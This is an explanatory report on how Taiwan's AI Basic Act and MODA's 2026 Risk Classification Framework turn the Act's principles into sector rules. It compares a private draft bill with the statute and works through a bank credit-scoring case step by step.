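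The ambiguity of "non-sensitive data" was already known in 2024. The Taiwan Association for Human Rights took the phrase to exclude only medical, genetic, criminal and similar records, and warned that the clause could conflict with the Personal Data Protection Act. Legislators could have removed the ambiguity by moving the cabinet's definition from the notes into the clause, but they kept the shorter phrase.

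### A different way to write the list

Wang Chi-Hsuan objected to the legal design of both the NSTC's draft and a private foundation's, and proposed specific changes. The foundation's draft appears to be the one that Chang Li-ching and colleagues (張麗卿, 2023) published as *人工智慧基本法草案*. The two drafts cover much the same values but treat them differently.

The private draft has five principles: autonomy, confidentiality, safety, inclusion and transparency. Sustainability appears as an overall aim, and accountability falls under transparency, on the reasoning that people can assign responsibility only for decisions they can explain and trace. The biggest difference is that the subject of the sentence is "the research, development and use of AI" (in translation), not the government, so the principles would apply to anyone who does these things.

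Later articles turn the principles into duties. Developers and providers would have to publish technical documents before putting an AI product on the market. If an assessment found a risk, they would also have to submit a plan for monitoring safety. For high-risk AI, a regulator would have to approve the plan first. The government would have to set up regular checks of safety, stability, traceability and explainability.

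In a 2024 article, Chang Chung-hsin criticised the NSTC's draft for lacking such duties. Fourteen of the draft's 18 articles dealt with what the government should do, and Chang wanted it to cover private organisations and individuals as well. The argument against doing this in a basic act is that the same duties would have to suit both a hospital and a video game studio. A start-up with three employees might also struggle with paperwork that a large company could hand to its lawyers. The private draft partly addressed this concern by reserving its strictest duties for high-risk AI.

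Some of the private draft's language did reach the statute. The draft's Article 11 contains almost the same duty to displaced workers as Article 15 of the text published by Taiwan's Presidential Office, but covers only people who become "involuntarily" unemployed. A translator who resigns because software has taken most of the work could ask for help under the Act, but the private draft might have excluded them.

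The Act omits the private draft's duties on companies. For example, the draft would have required the maker of a driverless bus that seriously injured a pedestrian to notify the regulator immediately, but the Act contains no duty to report accidents.

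## How do the principles shape the rules for each sector?

Because Article 4 binds only the government, its principles affect banks and hospitals mainly through the rules that sector regulators write. Articles 16 to 18 set out this process, and Article 19 covers the AI that government bodies use themselves.

### From the Act to a sector's rules

Under Article 16 of the text published by Taiwan's Presidential Office, MODA must draw on international standards for its risk framework. Sector regulators must follow the framework in their own rules and help industries write guidelines and codes of conduct.

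The article leaves regulators a lot of freedom. They must write rules according to "the need for managing the risks of AI applications" (in translation), so a regulator that sees no need could argue that it doesn't have to write any. The article also doesn't specify whether the rules must be binding. While the framework was still a draft, the Ministry of Digital Affairs expected regulators to turn it into "legally binding and directly enforceable" rules, according to the ministry's *AI Risk Taxonomy and Assessment Framework*. The final version also lets regulators use voluntary codes.

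Article 18 requires the government, by 14 January 2028, to change rules and administrative measures that do not conform to the Act and to write rules where none apply. The Act sets no consequence for missing the deadline. Until the new rules exist, the sector regulator must consult the NSTC on any point that existing rules do not cover, then interpret and apply those rules under the Act.

This interim arrangement may give the principles their most direct effect. For example, a nursing home might ask the health ministry whether software can watch residents at night and decide when to wake a carer. If no rule covers such systems, the ministry could answer that carers must be able to override the software, because Article 4 calls for human oversight. The ministry would struggle to punish a home that ignored this answer, since the Act contains no penalties. The arrangement applies only where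 no rule exists, while Article 11 deals with conflicts between rules.

### The Risk Classification Framework

MODA issued the Risk Classification Framework on 7 July 2026, with immediate effect. It covers civilian AI and excludes military systems. Companies need not follow the framework, but the lawyer Ken-Ying Tseng notes in *Taiwan's AI Risk Classification Framework* that later rules based on the framework will bind them.

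For each use of AI in its field, a regulator works through four steps:

1. List the uses. The regulator records what the system does, which technology it relies on, and who develops it, deploys it, uses it or feels its effects.
2. Identify the risks. The regulator compares the use with 20 risk types: eight flaws in technical design, six problems in operation and human interaction, and six effects on society and the environment.
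3. Assess the harm. The regulator decides whether the use could seriously harm national security, basic rights, life, property, social order or the environment.
4. Respond. The regulator checks how well existing laws and measures cover the risks, and plans new ones where they fall short.

In the third step, the regulator must assess risk without considering existing laws, administrative measures or technical protections. Software that controls a ventilator could kill a patient, so it counts as high-risk even if medical device law already requires thorough testing. This approach identifies dangerous uses in case a safeguard fails. It also makes the high-risk category broad, because possible harm is enough, with no minimum probability.

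A finding of high risk triggers the warnings under Article 5 and the liability scheme under Article 17. The regulator must consult MODA first, though the framework's checklist has no space to record the consultation. If the regulator ticks "hard to judge" instead, it must monitor the use and assess it again in the next review. A regulator reluctant to build a liability scheme might prefer this option.

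The measures in the fourth step range from encouragement to prohibition. A regulator can help an industry write a code of conduct, then praise companies that adopt it or favour them in public procurement. It can also demand documents or labels. For greater risks, it can require approval before deployment, outside audits, complaint channels, and event logs, which would restore the traceability that the Act left out. Regulators can combine measures and need not try the mildest first.

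The framework makes it harder to ban a harmful use of AI than the Act does. Article 16 of the Act imposes a duty to restrict or prohibit harmful uses, but the framework applies that duty only when current technical means cannot effectively manage or reduce the risk. For example, if criminals used a voice-cloning service to defraud pensioners and a filter would stop most of the calls, the framework would let the regulator require the filter and leave the service running. That is consistent with the Act if requiring a filter counts as a restriction. Otherwise, the framework has narrowed a statutory duty, which a ministry's framework should not be able to do.

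Regulators must also weigh the drawbacks of not adopting AI, including lost opportunities and weaker services. A hospital that rejects software for reading X-rays avoids the software's mistakes, but its patients may wait longer for a diagnosis. This comparison can influence which measures a regulator chooses, but it should not change the high-risk label, which depends only on possible serious harm. The checklist has six boxes for types of harm, but its only prompt about the drawbacks of not adopting AI is whether a new measure might affect AI innovation and use.

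### How closely the framework follows Article 4

The framework names the principles in Article 4 as the foundation of Taiwan's AI risk governance, but its checklist has a row for each risk and none for the principles. The framework does not match the risks to the principles, so the table below is an interpretation.

| Principle | Closest risk types in the framework |
|---|---|
| Sustainable development and well-being | Concentration of power and unfair sharing of benefits; inequality and worse jobs; environmental harm |
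| Human autonomy | Behaviour that departs from human intentions and values; over-reliance; loss of human autonomy; AI agents exceeding their authority |
| Privacy protection and data governance | Privacy harm and breaches of data protection law |
| Cybersecurity and safety | Security flaws and attacks; dangerous capabilities; use in cyberattacks |
| Transparency and explainability | Lack of transparency or explainability |
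| Fairness and non-discrimination | Unfair discrimination or bias |
| Accountability | None |
| No single clear match | Intellectual property; false or misleading information; illegal content; fraud and deepfakes; unbalanced competition between companies and countries; loss of value in human creative work; manipulation of public opinion |

The framework's risk types match the Act's principles most closely on privacy, transparency and fairness. The transparency risk goes further than the Act's transparency clause because it covers decision processes that people cannot understand or explain. A regulator that finds this risk therefore has a reason to require explanations as well as labels. The fairness risk, unlike the fairness clause, names ethnicity, gender and age as examples of protected groups.

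Accountability has no risk type of its own. It appears in the description of opaque systems, which make it harder to hold anyone responsible, and again in the fourth step, through Article 17. Operational safety also fits the risk types poorly. The driverless bus that cannot see in the rain belongs among the design flaws, but none of the eight design risks describes ordinary unreliability. Regulators can still record such unreliability because the framework includes an instruction to watch for unlisted risks.

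The framework treats intellectual property as a type of risk, although it was not made an eighth principle. One of the framework's examples of serious harm to basic rights is AI training on unlicensed work that deprives journalists or artists of their main income. A regulator could therefore treat such training as high-risk without having to find support for copyright in Article 4.

The checklist largely leaves out the government duties in Article 4 that aren't about preventing harm. A regulator could fill in all 20 rows without considering whether people receive suitable training or whether agencies could open more non-sensitive data. A completed checklist is therefore good evidence that a regulator followed Article 16, but weaker evidence that it followed Article 4.

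### Credit scoring, step by step

The framework's appendix includes two examples about credit and banking, which MODA marks as illustrations, not real Taiwanese cases. In one, an applicant fails a credit assessment and cannot appeal or get an explanation. In the other, particular groups lose access to basic financial services. Both examples fit the case of the shop owner whose bank refused a loan with the words "score insufficient".

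The Financial Supervisory Commission (FSC) would first record that banks use machine learning to score small loans from repayment histories and account data. The people involved would include the software developer, the bank's staff and the applicants.

In the second step, the FSC would probably tick discrimination, privacy and lack of transparency. It might add over-reliance, because loan officers could accept every score without checking it. The risk of generating illegal content would not apply to a system that produces only a number.

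In the third step, the FSC would ask whether the scoring could cause serious harm. Suppose the system refuses 30 of every 100 applicants from remote indigenous townships, but only 10 of every 100 applicants elsewhere with similar finances. The appendix lists both illustrations as serious harm to property, so the FSC would have good grounds to find the risk high. A bank with an appeals desk might reply that the illustration of an unexplained refusal does not apply to it. But the FSC must leave existing safeguards out of the assessment, so it would consider the desk only in the fourth step. The bank could argue more plausibly that refusing a small loan is not "serious" harm. The framework sets no threshold for seriousness and leaves the judgement to the regulator.

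In the fourth step, the FSC would review applicants' existing protections. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a legal guide by the law firm Lee and Li, describes the FSC's June 2024 guidelines on AI in finance as administrative guidance. The FSC might therefore rate the existing protection as partial. It could then require banks to give the main reasons for a refusal, let applicants ask for human review, and compare refusal rates between groups before launch. A ban would be hard to justify if these measures reduced the risk enough.

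The FSC would also weigh what applicants would lose without the software. If staff had to assess every application themselves, the shop owner might wait three weeks instead of a minute, and the bank might stop offering very small loans because each one would cost too much to review. If the FSC kept the high-risk label, banks would have to display a warning, and the government would have to decide whether the bank or the developer pays for a faulty score.

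These measures would serve transparency, fairness, human oversight and accountability, although the FSC would have chosen them by considering harm to property. The shop owner could not enforce the checklist, and could demand reasons only under a binding rule.

Expert opinion suggests that human review deserves particular attention. MODA's human rights assessment of March 2026 scored each risk from 1 to 25, using likelihood multiplied by impact. Decisions by government or companies without human review or a way to appeal scored 17.16. Unexplained decisions, including those on loans, scored 15.53, and bias scored 14.87. The experts also warned that some organisations leave the final decision to a person in name only, because the algorithm's result almost determines it. A rule on review should therefore give the reviewer enough time and authority to disagree with the algorithm.

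### The government's own use of AI

Article 19 requires government bodies to assess the risks whenever they use AI in their work or services, and to plan how to respond to them. This duty also covers low-risk uses. A city that answers tax questions with a chatbot has to assess the chatbot's risks, even if the worst likely outcome is a wrong filing date. The Act does not require the city to publish the assessment.

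The risks can be much greater in welfare. Experts consulted for the human rights assessment pointed to the Dutch childcare benefits algorithm and AI used in Danish welfare checks. They warned that biased systems without human intervention can systematically disadvantage groups such as migrant or low-income families.

Two weeks after the Act took effect, MODA issued a 95-page handbook for agencies, the *Public Sector AI Playbook* (2026). It quotes all seven principles, then covers practical questions such as whether a problem suits AI and whether the agency has enough data. It advises agencies to run small trials first and not to adopt AI for its own sake. Agencies are not required to follow this advice, but skipping the risk assessment would violate Article 19.

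### What regulators had issued by late 2026

Much of the sector guidance is older than the Act, and most of it is voluntary. The table lists the main documents.

| Document | Date | Legal force | Relation to the Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSC guidelines on AI in finance | June 2024 | Guidance | Predate it |
| Health ministry guidance on planned changes to AI medical software | September 2024 | Guidance | Predates it |
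| Culture ministry guidance on generative AI in the arts | July 2025 | Guidance | Predates it |
| MODA's handbook for public agencies | January 2026 | Reference | Quotes all seven principles |
| Impact assessments on children, human rights and gender | March 2026 | Not binding | Cite several principles |
| Broadcasting regulator's guidance on AI in news | June 2026 | Reference for self-regulation | Follows the Act |
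| Risk Classification Framework | July 2026 | Binds sector regulators | Implements Article 16 and cites Article 4 |

MODA hoped the labour, finance, health and education sectors would use the checklist first, and by May 2026 it had begun discussions with their regulators, as Chambers reports. The labour ministry had already committed to guidelines on telling workers when an employer introduces AI. In June, the technology news site iThome (2026) reported that the health ministry had issued guidance on generative AI in medicine, focusing on six risks and supply chain transparency.

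Broadcasting provides the clearest example of a regulator acting after the Act. On 10 June the National Communications Commission (NCC) adopted guidance on AI in news, which says broadcasters should label AI-generated content clearly and throughout. CNA's *NCC：廣電媒體新聞涉AI生成內容 應清楚揭露全程標示* (2026) describes the guidance as a reference for broadcasters' own rules. According to iThome, the guidance also calls for human review, fact-checking and records of how newsrooms use AI.

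These measures fit the principles of transparency, human autonomy and accountability well. Focus Taiwan's *Broadcast media regulator issues guidelines on AI-generated content* (2026) reports that the NCC issued them in line with the Act. But the guidance came out four weeks before the Risk Classification Framework, so it can't be used to judge how well the four steps work.

MODA and other agencies surveyed experts and officials for the three impact assessments that the legislature had requested, and received 38 valid responses. They published the results in March. The reports cite principles such as fairness and privacy, but describe the experts' proposals as ideas for further study, not government commitments. The reports used 18 risk types, and the framework later added two more, for AI agents that exceed their authority and for the manipulation of public opinion.

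The children's assessment, *AI 應用發展兒少影響評估報告* (2026), and the gender assessment, *AI 應用發展性別影響評估報告* (2026), both ranked deepfakes as the top risk, while the human rights assessment ranked AI-assisted cyberattacks first. The organisers of the children's assessment could not gather enough first-hand views from children and their carers because the deadline was short. Its experts called for complaint mechanisms for almost every risk to children, and the report treats the lack of such mechanisms as a gap in current governance.

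The children's assessment also reports that MODA was adding child-related tests to its evaluation scheme for AI products. This helps carry out Article 5, which requires MODA and other agencies to consult industry, scholars, civil society and legal experts and then provide or recommend testing tools.

Victims of sexual deepfakes already have some binding protection without waiting for a rule under Article 16. In 2023 the legislature amended four laws to deal with sexual images, including those altered with AI, and created a legal basis for reporting and removing them.

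Taiwan's intellectual property office was close to publishing copyright guidance in August 2026, according to ETtoday's *智慧財產局：生成式AI引用「媒體資料」須取得授權* (2026). The draft advised developers to obtain licences for training data or use lawful sources such as open government data. The office based its position on copyright law, which protects commentary and similar media content.

MODA has also been negotiating with Google, Meta and the messaging company LINE over labels for AI-generated images. Newtalk's *數發部擬推3機制 促Meta等平台落實AI生成影像標示* (2026) describes a three-part plan in which platforms would let users declare AI images on upload, add labels automatically when their systems detect hidden markers, and accept reports of unlabeled AI images. MODA wants the label to be obvious but does not prescribe its size or position. It objected that YouTube users had to open an extra menu to see the label.

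As of October 2026, the plan was not binding. Google was moving faster than Meta, which was still making technical changes. LINE would start with public content such as advertisements, because labelling images in private chats would raise privacy concerns.
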